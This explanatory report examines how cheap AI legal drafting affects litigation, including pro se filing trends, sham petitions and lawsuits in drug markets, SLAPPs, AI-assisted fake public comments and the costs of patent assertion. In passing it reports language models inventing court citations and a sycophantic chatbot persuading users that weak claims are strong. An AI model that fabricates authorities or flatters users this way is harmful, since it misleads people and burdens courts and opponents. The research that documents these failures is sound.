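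The Lexos case, in which a judge fined lawyers over defective AI-generated material, is better evidence that lawyers are using AI in patent litigation. But it doesn't show whether cheap drafting led anyone to sue. To learn that, investigators would need a firm's internal records of which targets it considered, what it spent on each and why it decided to sue. The FTC could demand such records, as it did for its 2016 study, though most of the firms in that study hadn't tracked what their suits cost.

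## What happened in ordinary civil courts once AI could draft a complaint?

Courts publish far more about their cases than patent-assertion firms do about theirs, and court records offer the best natural test so far of cheap legal drafting. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get a passable complaint for almost nothing. Most people who sue this way want redress for something that happened to them, such as an unfair dismissal or a wrongful foreclosure. They aren't firms seeking rents, so their behavior is only indirect evidence of what a company with a legal department would do.

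Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' petitions and mass litigation. From 2005 to 2022, the share of cases with a pro se litigant, someone who goes to court without a lawyer, stayed near 11 percent. It was 11.4 percent in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The yearly number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not become rarer, so many of the new plaintiffs are probably people who would otherwise not have sued.

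*The New Pro Se* counts only plaintiffs across 2.8 million filings and finds almost the same result. The share without a lawyer averaged 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release and 16.94 percent after it. It reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

### Which cases grew?

The increase varied a great deal between types of case. These are the changes in the share of plaintiffs without lawyers that *The New Pro Se* reports for the larger categories:

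| Type of case | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Other statutory claims, such as consumer credit | +8.28 |
| Civil rights | +7.44 |
| Real property, including foreclosure | +7.23 |
| Personal injury and other torts | +5.23 |
| Contract | +3.28 |
| Labor | +0.61 |
| Intellectual property | +0.14 |
| Social Security | −2.31 |
| Immigration | −3.73 |

The change for intellectual property is small enough to be chance. Shah and Levy found the same pattern when they split 86 categories of case into two halves by how often people had represented themselves before AI. The pro se share rose sharply in the half where this was common, which they call "simple" and which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. It barely moved in the "complex" half, which includes patents, securities and insurance. The labels fit reasonably well, since the federal courts publish standard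 complaint forms for the types of claim in 63 percent of the simple cases and in none of the complex ones.

One explanation is that expertise still matters in complex cases. Even with a well-written complaint, a patent owner still has to match the patent's claims to a product, argue over what the claims mean and pay experts. AI agents' poor scores on claim charts fit this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that the people who bring patent and securities suits already had lawyers. Federal courts don't let a company represent itself, so a patent-assertion firm can't appear among the pro se plaintiffs, however much AI it uses. Before AI, only 2.6 percent of patent cases had a pro se litigant. Social Security appeals support this explanation, because they suggest that people don't prefer a chatbot when human help is easy to get. Representatives handle most of these appeals for capped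 fees, and according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, the pro se share fell from 6.4 to 4.0 percent.

A surge in Vermont suggests that some of the complex cases were less complex than they looked. Before 2022, the state's federal court received about 45 pro se cases a year, and in fiscal 2024 it received more than 1,100. Nearly all the new ones asked a judge to order the immigration service to decide a pending application. Shah and Levy classify this type of case as complex, and the pro se share of immigration cases as a whole fell. But immigrants had started sharing instructions online that hundreds of people with no legal training could follow. One widely read Reddit post described getting Microsoft's Copilot to write the petition and then paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to polish it.

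No such recipe seems to exist yet for patent suits. A lone inventor can sue without a lawyer, and the flat figures for intellectual property suggest that few have started doing so. Those figures are much weaker evidence about firms, whose lawyers could always draft a complaint. The count of patent suits, which includes firms, doesn't show a clear AI effect either.

### Is AI really the cause?

Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. After that, the share flagged rose every year, from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. Shah and Levy say they can't identify a causal effect because everyone got access to the same tools at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they call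 the increase "technology-driven".

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the original paper claims more than its data support. It notes that filings with and without lawyers both began to rise in 2021, after a dip in the pandemic and well before ChatGPT. The number of filings did rise then, but the share filed without lawyers (pro se) hardly moved until fiscal 2024. *The New Pro Se* finds that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT came out and by 3.0 points a year afterwards.

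Georgetown Law thinks economic hardship is at least as good an explanation. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on debts such as credit card bills get sued and can't afford a lawyer. Georgetown Law also suggests that wealth could explain the split between simple and complex cases, since patent holders and shareholders can usually afford lawyers, while people facing foreclosure can't.

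Shah and Levy found that the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. If people were mainly getting sued over debts, the number of defendants without lawyers should have risen. Hardship could also lead people to bring their own suits without a lawyer, but then a growing share of these plaintiffs should have asked the court to waive its filing fee. That share fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

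Sources disagree about whether the pro se share rose around the last big recession. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing that it climbed from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* finds that it stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent in every year from 2005 to 2022, based on the annual court tables for 89 districts. The choice of data may explain part of the disagreement, because Shah and Levy used two court datasets and one gives a pro se share a few points higher than the other.

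The same paper, whose authors all work for the AI company micro1, compares ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts. By fiscal 2025, the pro se share of ordinary cases had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' share, or 5.7 after an adjustment for earlier trends. This comparison rules out causes that affect a whole court, such as a change in how clerks record cases, but not household debt, which affects prisoners much less. Also, about 90 percent of prisoners already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise. California's small-claims courts are a more useful comparison. Lawyers aren't allowed to appear there and the complaint is a one-page form, so AI saves almost no drafting. Filings there haven't gone up, although hardship alone should have increased them too.

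Georgetown Law's best alternative explanation is that federal agencies cut back enforcement. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost 70 percent of its lawyers. People who might once have relied on an agency had to sue for themselves, and the kinds of case they had to bring were the ones that grew most. The cutbacks began in early 2025, so they can't explain why the pro se share rose by three percentage points in fiscal 2024, but they could explain part of the larger jump in the number of cases the following year.

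Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors. It says the accuracy test that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram didn't include legal text, and that other detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which answers part of this objection because those complaints are legal text. But lawyers wrote many of them, so the error rate could be higher for pro se litigants. If Pangram missed AI text, the true share would be higher than 18 percent. Georgetown Law mistakenly describes the sample as pro se filings, when it included complaints by lawyers and probably too few by people without them.

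AI probably caused a good part of the increase. The timing, the types of case and the text are all evidence for this, and no other explanation fits all three. It is still unclear how much of the 2025 jump AI caused.

### Do the new plaintiffs win?

*The New Pro Se* scored 12,842 civil rights and statutory complaints filed by people without lawyers on features typical of AI text, such as sentences of similar length and words that AI favors. Among complaints that did not use a court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The high-scoring complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the rest.

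The flagged plaintiffs did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered. The flagged plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of clear judgments and the others 8.4 percent, but only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment, so the difference means little. AI may not have made any given complaint worse. People with weak cases may be more likely to use it, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may convince someone that a weak claim is strong.

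Shah and Levy found little overall change in results. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals by a judge rose from about 60 to 63 percent and settlements from 20 to 23 percent, while losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. The two studies are compatible, because a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in a seventh of complaints would raise the average by only about one point.

The percentages stayed stable as the number of cases grew, so more people got something. Settlements in these quickly resolved cases rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Some of the settlements surely compensated people who had been wronged and couldn't afford a lawyer. Others may have been nuisance payments, and the court data can't separate the two.

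People without lawyers need help. A New York legal aid lawyer told reporters that up to half of low-income tenants facing eviction still come to court alone, despite a 2017 law that guarantees them a lawyer. Judge Michael Scudder of the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote, in a decision quoted by The Decoder, that AI offers "great promise for enhancing access to justice". AI seems to be reaching new people. In *The New Pro Se*, 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of other complaints.

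### What do the extra filings cost everyone else?

A court's docket lists everything the parties file and the judge orders. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to cases and counted the entries from each case's first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases were producing 158 percent more of these early entries per court than before AI. Early entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, but most of the increase came from growth in the number of cases, which was almost 90 percent judging from these figures.

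Cases with lawyers also got busier, with docket entries up 23 percent. This fits the prediction that parties will argue more when arguing costs less, although an entry can be anything from a long motion to a one-line notice. Courts have kept up so far, and the share of pro se cases that end within 180 days is about what it was before the pandemic.

After a judge in Minnesota dismissed his complaint, a man named Sauve filed a new, neatly typed one with 50 additional filings, including a "case law synthesis", according to TechSpot. The court dismissed this complaint too, but only after staff had read, captioned and entered every document. Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz then ordered that any further filings would be "shredded without any additional notice".

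An order like that takes few resources and works against one persistent person. It does nothing about first-time filers, who have no history to justify one. A firm that sues through a series of companies could also start again under another name.

Defendants have to read the filings as well. *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration* (Mealey's, 2025) describes a Nevada case in which a defendant complained that "a few well-placed computer clicks" by the plaintiff had forced everyone else to search the record for mistakes. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that mortgage companies face pro se suits full of invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. Briggett, in *AI-Fueled Pro Se Suits Pose Rising Risk For Lenders*, warns that more sophisticated filings by borrowers can prolong loan enforcement. He is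 a lawyer writing for lenders, but the incentive he describes is plausible, since a borrower who is losing a house gains from delay even if the argument fails.

### Who checks the citations?

Language models sometimes invent court decisions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, from both lawyers and pro se litigants, and the number is growing each year. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts over a dozen pro se suits against employers in which judges recently warned or punished plaintiffs for false or misstated precedents.

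Liu and colleagues also gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT released between late 2023 and late 2025. The earliest versions invented or misnamed about 25 percent of the cases they cited. The rate fell to 1.2 percent for a mid-2024 version but was 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1. Today's models may do better. The newer versions tested also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. An opponent has to look up every citation to find the false ones, so a lower error rate doesn't reduce the work much.

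AI can do some of the checking. The best agent in the study found 84 percent of the errors the researchers had planted, but judging by its overall score, it also raised about three false alarms for every two real errors it found. It was good at spotting cases that don't exist and much worse at spotting wrong page numbers. Some of its failures came from lacking access to legal databases, which pro se litigants often can't afford.

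### Are debt collectors using AI too?

Companies that file suits in bulk resemble the rent-seekers in the earlier sections more than most pro se plaintiffs do. Georgetown Law argues that these companies are the real danger, because a handful of them bring most predatory debt suits and hope to win by default. It says studies of state courts show corporate filers using AI, particularly for debt collection, but gives no figures.

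The best recent evidence from state courts is a Stanford study of San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, described in KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. It found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil suits filed in 2026, excluding debt collection. The researchers had to calibrate their detectors for legal text because ordinary ones work poorly on its vocabulary and boilerplate.

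Debt collectors probably gain little from cheaper drafting. Their complaints differ mainly in the name and the amount, and ordinary software could fill those in long before ChatGPT. Their advantage is that many defendants never respond. Stanford Law School's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* also describes this problem in eviction and foreclosure cases. Some defendants can't get a lawyer, and others find the process confusing.

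AI could help these defendants more than it helps the collectors, by explaining the papers and drafting an answer. But a great many defendants would have to use it to make the suits unprofitable. Suppose a suit costs $150 to file, a default brings in $750 on average, and the collector drops any case the defendant answers. The collector then loses money only if more than four in five defendants answer.

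## How are lawsuits, petitions and comments used to shut out rivals and critics?

A company with a monopoly to protect can profit from a case it loses, as long as its rival has to stay off the market while the case is pending, whereas a debt collector has to win its case, if only by default.

### Forty-six filings about one antibiotic

Vancocin is an antibiotic capsule for a dangerous gut infection. ViroPharma, a small company that had never made a profit, bought the rights to it in November 2004. By 2011 the average wholesale price of the smaller capsule had risen from $6.38 to $24.61, and annual US sales were almost $300 million.

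Vancocin had no patent protection. According to the Third Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Shire Viropharma, Inc* (2019), the main barrier to generics was the FDA's advice that their makers run trials on sick patients. In February 2006, the FDA told one generic maker that a laboratory test of how the capsules dissolve would be enough.

ViroPharma answered in March 2006 with a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone can make to a federal agency. At the time, the FDA automatically suspended approval of a generic when the brand company filed such a petition. Over the next six years, ViroPharma made 43 filings with the FDA and sued the agency three times.

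The FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief*, which never went to trial, alleges that a consultant who had once run the relevant FDA division told ViroPharma in 2005 that it couldn't persuade the agency without clinical data. ViroPharma never submitted any that supported its position. Another consultant's plan suggested petitions and lawsuits before generic approvals "to slow them down". After sixteen outside experts advising the FDA voted unanimously against ViroPharma's position in August 2009, the company made 23 more filings.

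Judging by the dates in the complaint, ViroPharma submitted 14 documents twice, once to the petition file and once as a public comment, so the 43 filings contained only about 29 different documents. In early 2010, it sent the FDA 103 questions, many about particular documents or employees. The agency later called these questions an improper use of the petition process. On April 9, 2012, the FDA rejected the company's scientific arguments in an 85-page reply and approved three generics. According to FDLI's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020), the brand-name drug lost 70 percent of its sales within a few months.

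The first generic maker had applied in March 2007, so it waited five years for approval. Ordinary review would have taken part of that time, but in mid-2008 a consulting firm told ViroPharma that its petition was "the only thing holding up final approval". If the firm was right, the filings delayed approval by almost four years. Even if each of the 29 documents had cost $100,000 to prepare, the total would have equaled less than four days of sales at the 2011 rate. Cheaper drafting wouldn't have changed ViroPharma's decision to file, but it could have led the company to file more, since a language model can turn an agency's own documents into hundreds of questions in an afternoon.

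Congress has since made this tactic less useful. The FDA may not delay a generic because of a petition filed from September 2007 on unless it finds the delay necessary to protect public health. The rule did not cover ViroPharma's petition, which was filed earlier. The FDA has continued to warn Congress about companies that file one petition after another on the same drug, because each petition may need its own answer.

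The FTC sued in February 2017, almost five years after the generics arrived, and lost. The law it used allows a federal suit against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules on competition. But by then ViroPharma's campaign was over, and its owner, Shire, no longer had the drug. Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission's Wings* (2019) points out that neither the trial court nor the appeals court based its decision on whether the filings were abusive.

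### The right to ask

If the case had continued, the company would have relied on the First Amendment, which protects the right to petition the government. Under the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, asking the government for something that would hurt a competitor doesn't violate antitrust law, even if that harm is the only goal. In the 1961 case, railroads had paid for a publicity campaign to get laws passed against truckers and disguised much of it as the opinions of independent groups. The Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the campaign, but it left an exception for shams, in which the petitioner uses the process itself to hurt a competitor and doesn't care about the result.

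The Supreme Court defined a sham lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). Film studios had sued a Palm Springs resort for copyright infringement because it rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. The studios lost, but the Court rejected the resort's argument that the suit had been a sham. A suit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. Only then may a court ask whether the plaintiff was using the litigation process itself to harm a competitor. The studios' motives didn't matter because they had a fair argument.

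Stevens, in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*, agreed with the result but not with the definition. He thought a plaintiff might realistically expect to win something and still have no reasonable ground for suing. His view is close to the earlier test of whether a filing would be worth making without the cost and delay it imposes on others.

The majority's rule can miss such cases. Suppose a suit with a 20 percent chance of success keeps a rival out of a $300 million-a-year market for thirty months. The owner protects up to $750 million in sales and would sue even with no chance of winning, but a 20 percent chance may be enough to make the suit lawful.

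*Noerr-Pennington* (2014) makes a good case for keeping the exception narrow. The article argues that a broader one would discourage honest claims that are unlikely to succeed, including those that ask a court to change the law. A defendant who loses an antitrust case can owe triple damages, so an inventor who faced that risk after every lost suit might not sue a real infringer.

### The AndroGel suits

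AbbVie and its partner Besins owned a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel. In 2011 they sued Teva and Perrigo, two companies that wanted to sell rival gels. If a brand company sues promptly over a patent it has listed with the FDA, the agency generally can't approve the rival product for up to thirty months unless a court rules sooner. The brand company therefore gets something like a temporary injunction just by suing, before any judge has looked at the evidence.

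The patent covered a gel with one ingredient that carries the drug through the skin, and Teva and Perrigo used different ones. The patent's owners had dropped a claim to Perrigo's ingredient to get the examiner's approval, so they had little hope of recovering it in court. Perrigo still settled within weeks and agreed not to sell its gel until December 2014.

The FTC sued in 2014. In its 2018 opinion, the trial court, the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, required the FTC to prove that the suits were objectively baseless, that the companies had brought them in bad faith and that the companies had monopoly power. The court found for the FTC on all three and ordered the companies to pay $448 million, which the FTC called its largest award ever in a litigated antitrust case.

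In September 2020, the Third Circuit upheld only part of that ruling. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses $448 Million FTC Penalty Imposed Against Generic Pharmaceutical* explains that the judges agreed the Perrigo suit was a sham but found the Teva suit was not. The owners hadn't given up Teva's ingredient as specifically, so they still had an argument against Teva. The court also revived a separate claim that AbbVie had paid Teva to stay out of the market.

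However, the judges cancelled the whole award. Policy & Medicine's *Court of Appeals Overturns $448 Million Disgorgement Against AbbVie* (2020) reports that they held the trial judge had no authority under federal law to order it. The Supreme Court read the same statute the same way in another case in 2021, and the FTC dropped the rest of its suit that July. The FTC had proved that the companies ran a sham lawsuit, but they could keep, in its words, "all of the ill-gotten gains". Buyers who overpaid can still bring their own antitrust suits, but they also have to prove that the lawsuit was a sham.

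### When there are many filings

A test that considers one suit at a time doesn't fit a campaign like ViroPharma's, because the twentieth filing might look reasonable to someone who hadn't read the other nineteen. The American Bar Association (2021) counts five federal appeals courts that use a looser test for a series of filings and two that don't. Under the looser test, a court asks whether the filings were made without regard to their merits, to do harm through the burden of the process.

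In *Hanover 3201 Realty v. Village Supermarkets* (2015), as summarized by FindLaw, a supermarket company had challenged a series of government permits for a property developer, allegedly to keep a competing store from opening. The Third Circuit held that the developer had alleged enough for the sham exception to apply. Dechert notes that the trial judge in the ViroPharma case also rejected the company's free-petition defense before dismissing the suit on other grounds.

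The looser test can also miss abusive filers, because courts that use it look at how often the filer won. A company that wins a fair share of the time is hard to catch, whatever its motives. This matters for patents because a patent application is also a petition to the government.

### Why Humira's patents were not an antitrust violation

The city of Baltimore and several benefit plans that had paid for Humira argued that AbbVie's patents on the drug were an illegal barrier to competition. They counted 132 patents, including many that AbbVie never took to court. The trial judge observed that more than half of AbbVie's patent applications had succeeded, which suggests that they were not a sham.

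In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. AbbVie Inc*, the Seventh Circuit agreed in August 2022 that the buyers had no case. Easterbrook (2022), who wrote the opinion, asked why a company that had made 132 inventions couldn't hold 132 patents, and noted that Thomas Edison had 1,093, according to Proskauer's *The Seventh Circuit Asks, "What's Wrong With Having Lots of Patents?"* (2022). On this view, a valid patent is supposed to keep rivals out, and owning many is no worse than owning one. National Law Review's *In the Weeds?* reads the decision as requiring buyers to prove that the patents were invalid. At Goode and Chao's estimate of $774,000 per challenge, contesting all 132 would cost about $102 million.

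Two commentaries dispute the ruling or its scope. Competition Policy International's *Back to 2012* argues that the ruling ignores *FTC v. Actavis*, a 2013 decision in which the Supreme Court said courts should judge patent settlements by their effect on competition as well as by patent law. Bayer (2022) writes in *Seventh Circuit's Rejection of Insurers' Monopolization Case is Not the Final Word* that a better-supported version of the buyers' theory could still succeed. But for now, a company that used AI to double its patent portfolio would face little antitrust risk in this court as long as examiners kept granting the patents.

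### Can AI make a sham look respectable?

The sham test depends on the law and the facts, so good writing doesn't help a filing without legal or factual support. AbbVie could afford excellent lawyers, but its suit against Perrigo still failed because of what the patent's owners had told the examiner years earlier, and a language model can't change that record. ViroPharma's petitions failed because it had no data from patients, which a language model can't produce without a clinical trial.

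AI may help more with filings near the line between a sham and a merely weak case. The Teva suit shows how little it takes to cross that line. Software that reads every relevant decision might find that one court once accepted a similar argument, even when a lawyer with a week to search might find no respectable argument at all. A filer can also try fifty theories privately and use the best. Large drug companies could already pay people to do this, so the change would matter most for smaller filers. This is a prediction, since no sham ruling yet seems to have depended on an argument that AI found.

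AI could also affect the evidence of motive. The consultants' reports were among the FTC's best evidence against ViroPharma. A company that asked a chatbot how to delay a competitor might create an equally damaging record, unless a court treated the conversation as confidential legal work. Making many filings is also risky in courts that use the looser test, since an investigator can use software to find the same argument reworded across hundreds of them.

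### Suits against critics

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit meant to silence a critic. The plaintiff succeeds, even without winning in court, if the critic retracts or other people decide to keep quiet.

In 2016 the Canadian logging company Resolute Forest Products sued Greenpeace in a US federal court for racketeering and defamation over a campaign against its logging. A judge dismissed the suit in 2017 but let the company refile. In 2019 he dismissed the racketeering claims and most of the others, leaving only a dispute about a few statements on one area of Quebec. Greenpeace won the remaining dispute in 2023, almost seven years after the suit began. Greenpeace called the case a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation), while Resolute said it was defending itself against lies. The judge let part of the case proceed, which shows why it is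 hard to identify a SLAPP early on, when doing so would save the defendant the most money.

Many American states let a judge quickly dismiss lawsuits over public criticism unless the plaintiff can produce evidence. Those laws don't cover threatening letters that never lead to a suit. AI makes it cheap to search reviews and social media for criticism and send each author a letter quoting what they wrote. A large organization like Greenpeace has lawyers, but someone who gets such a letter over a bad review of a builder may just delete the review.

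### Comments that people say they didn't write

Before adopting a rule, agencies usually invite public comments. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted seven to five to reject rules that would have phased out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules. A spokesperson told Canary Media that this number was unusually high (*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*).

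In an investigation republished by Government Technology, the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Agency staff confirmed the connection. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign, and Canary Media reports that the consultant who hired CiviClick had ties to industry. It is still unclear who paid.

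When staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written to the agency or didn't know about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). The advocates want prosecutors to find out whose names the campaign used without permission. Three denials justify an investigation but don't show what share of the 20,000 messages was false.

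The use of CiviClick's platform is therefore established, but how much of the text AI wrote is less certain. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. The magazine also says the emails swayed the decision. That is possible, since one changed vote would have produced a tie, but board members may have had other reasons to vote no. The evidence is weaker in North Carolina, where CleanTechnica reports similar allegations against CiviClick in disputes over gas infrastructure.

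False names are a bigger problem here than AI. If 20,000 people had read and approved their messages, using AI to help with the wording would be no worse than using a printed postcard. Fake comments also appeared on a much larger scale before generative AI. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal internet rule were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them.

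With AI, a campaign can word every letter differently. Staff can group 20,000 identical letters and answer them once, but when the wording varies, somebody has to work out that the letters make the same point. Software can help with that sorting, but it can't stop board members from taking a full inbox as a sign of public opinion. Laws against impersonation are a better fit for this problem than antitrust law, which is unlikely to help because the Supreme Court protected the railroads' disguised campaign in 1961.

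Some AI use in local planning is certain because it is sold as a service. In Britain, a service called Objector, which the Guardian reported on in November 2025, uses AI to scan a planning application for possible grounds of refusal and write an objection for £45. A couple started it after spending hundreds of hours fighting a development near their home. A shop could use it just as easily to try to keep a competitor off the street, and the council would still have to consider any valid planning point.

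Takedown notices, which ask a website or search engine to remove something for infringing a copyright or trademark, are short forms that need even less writing, so AI saves the sender little time. In a 2023 lawsuit, Google alleged that a group had used false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web pages to get competitors removed from Google's search results. A small seller can lose days of sales before anyone reads its reply to a notice.

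## How large could the harm be?

Estimates of the harm often add together settlement payments, legal fees and the value of abandoned products. Suppose a shop pays a patent owner $50,000 to end a suit after each side has spent $20,000 on lawyers, and then cancels a new product for fear of another suit. The owner can still spend the $50,000, so counting it as a loss to society overstates the harm. It still matters, because the hope of getting it is why the owner sued. Society did lose the $40,000 spent on lawyers, whose work could have gone into something useful, and whatever the cancelled product would have been worth beyond its cost.

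### The $29 billion estimate

*The Direct Costs from NPE Disputes* (Bessen and Meurer, 2014) gives the best-known total for patent-assertion suits. It estimates that suits and demands by non-practicing entities (NPEs) cost their targets $29 billion in 2011. RPX, which helps companies manage patent risk, asked about 250 companies what they had spent on outside lawyers and on payments to patent owners. 82 answered about lawsuits and 46 about demands that never reached court. Bessen and Meurer used the answers to predict average costs for companies of different sizes, then multiplied these by the 5,842 defenses that companies mounted in 2011. Including a share of the cost of out-of-court claims, the predicted average per defense was $3.17 million for companies with less than $1 billion in revenue and $7.59 million for larger ones.

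Most suits cost far less than that. The median cost was $318,000 for the smaller companies and $646,000 for the larger ones. Among the larger companies, the most expensive 5 percent of defenses made up about two-thirds of the total cost. The year was also unusual because some patent owners hurried to file before a new law restricted suits against several defendants at once.

Schwartz and Kesan (2014), in *Analyzing the Role of Non-Practicing Entities in the Patent System*, call Bessen and Meurer's $29 billion estimate the highest possible figure. The estimate comes from a survey of RPX clients, who probably went to RPX because their patent disputes were unusually expensive. Of the respondents, 72 percent were publicly traded, compared with 14 percent of all NPE defendants. Bessen and Meurer respond that the payments in their survey match the licence income of ten publicly traded assertion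 firms, about $3.8 million for each company sued. Schwartz and Kesan think publicly traded assertion firms demand more than most, so the two figures may match only because both samples are too high.

The FTC's confidential records give some support to Schwartz and Kesan. The 22 firms the FTC studied took in about $4 billion over almost six years, while Bessen and Meurer's total implies about $22 billion in payments from claims begun in 2011 alone. The FTC covered only part of the industry, but the gap is very large. Even so, the harm could exceed Bessen and Meurer's $29 billion, because their survey left out the time spent by companies' own staff and any company that received demands but was never a defendant.

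Schwartz and Kesan also object that about 77 percent of the total consists of payments to patent owners, which are what the patent system is supposed to produce when a patent is valid. That leaves 23 percent, or $6.7 billion, in defendants' legal costs. But the patent owners also spent money to collect those payments. Using the accounts of listed assertion firms, Bessen and Meurer estimated where each $100 of defendants' costs went:

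| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Running the assertion firms | $47 |
| Defendants' legal costs | $23 |
| The assertion firms' own research | $15 |
| The assertion firms' profits | $10 |
| Independent inventors | $5 |

By this count, about $70 of every $100 was spent on the dispute and the business of pursuing it, so treating all the payments as harmless transfers understates the loss. If the same share applied to the whole $29 billion, about $20 billion in resources would have been used up. That is a big extrapolation, since listed firms brought only about a sixth of the suits, and some of their spending was on enforcing good patents.

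Stock prices give a larger figure. *The Private and Social Costs of Patent Trolls* (Bessen, Ford and Meurer, 2011) measured how companies' share prices moved when NPEs sued them, and linked the suits to half a trillion dollars in lost wealth, including about $80 billion a year in the later years. Share prices can reflect distracted managers and lost customers, which a survey of legal bills misses. But if a customer leaves the sued company for a competitor, the competitor's shareholders gain much of what the sued company's shareholders lose.

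Neither figure includes suits by companies that sell products, such as AbbVie's suits over Humira. Lemley and Melamed (2013) argue that such suits can create problems at least as costly as those from patent trolls.

### Do the companies sued innovate less?

Cohen and colleagues reached their estimate of a 20 percent cut in research spending by comparing two groups of companies that NPEs had sued: those that settled or lost, and those that won or had their cases dismissed. Research spending in the two groups had moved in parallel before the suits. In a simple before-and-after comparison, spending at the companies that settled or lost then fell by $164 million a year relative to the others.

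The payments themselves can't explain such a large drop. In Bessen and Meurer's survey, the average suit cost a large company $8.8 million, including the settlement, and the drop was almost twenty times that. Managers may have abandoned projects that could attract more suits, or the companies that settled may already have had less promising research.

A study by Catherine Tucker, which Bessen and Meurer describe, followed one group of suits more closely. The assertion firm Acacia sued several makers of medical imaging software, and their sales of that software fell by a third. Tucker compared these sales with the same companies' sales of text-based medical software and with sales of imaging software by companies Acacia hadn't sued. She attributes the drop to a lack of small product improvements during the litigation, and suspects the companies feared that any change would create new legal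 risks. The comparison is careful but covers only one set of suits.

The evidence for smaller companies is mostly self-reported. In Colleen Chien's survey of 223 technology start-ups, 40 percent of respondents said that a patent demand had caused a serious problem, such as delayed hiring, a changed product or a lower valuation. The smallest companies were the most likely to report a significant effect. Founders with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer, which would make the harm look more common than it is.

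### What did the delay to Humira's rivals cost?

A single drug can involve as much money as a year of patent-assertion suits. For its *Drug Pricing Investigation* (2021), the House Committee on Oversight and Reform obtained a February 2014 presentation in which AbbVie executives expected three to five biosimilars of Humira on the US market by early 2017. The committee's staff concluded from the presentation's forecast of the fall in Humira's price that competition on this schedule would have saved the US health system at least $19 billion between 2016 and 2023.

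The $19 billion figure covers only cuts in Humira's own price, so it leaves out what patients and insurers would have saved by switching to a cheaper biosimilar. But it relies on AbbVie's forecast of when competitors would enter the market, made years before it settled with them. AbbVie says the settlements let competitors in early, since its last patent expires in 2037. The staff point out that in December 2017 AbbVie executives still expected the patents to hold only until 2022. If some of the patents were valid, part of the delay was lawful, and the $19 billion overstates the harm from weak patents.

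When biosimilars arrived in 2023, few patients switched. *PBM Rebate Schemes to Suppress Biosimilar Humira Cost U.S. Patients $6 Billion*, from the Biosimilars Council, an industry group, puts the biosimilars' market share after about a year at less than 2 percent. One reason, according to KFF Health News' *Save Billions or Stick With Humira?*, is that AbbVie's discounts and rebates made its drug more competitive. The $19 billion estimate could still hold despite the slow switching, because rebates also save buyers money if the middlemen who negotiate them pass them on.

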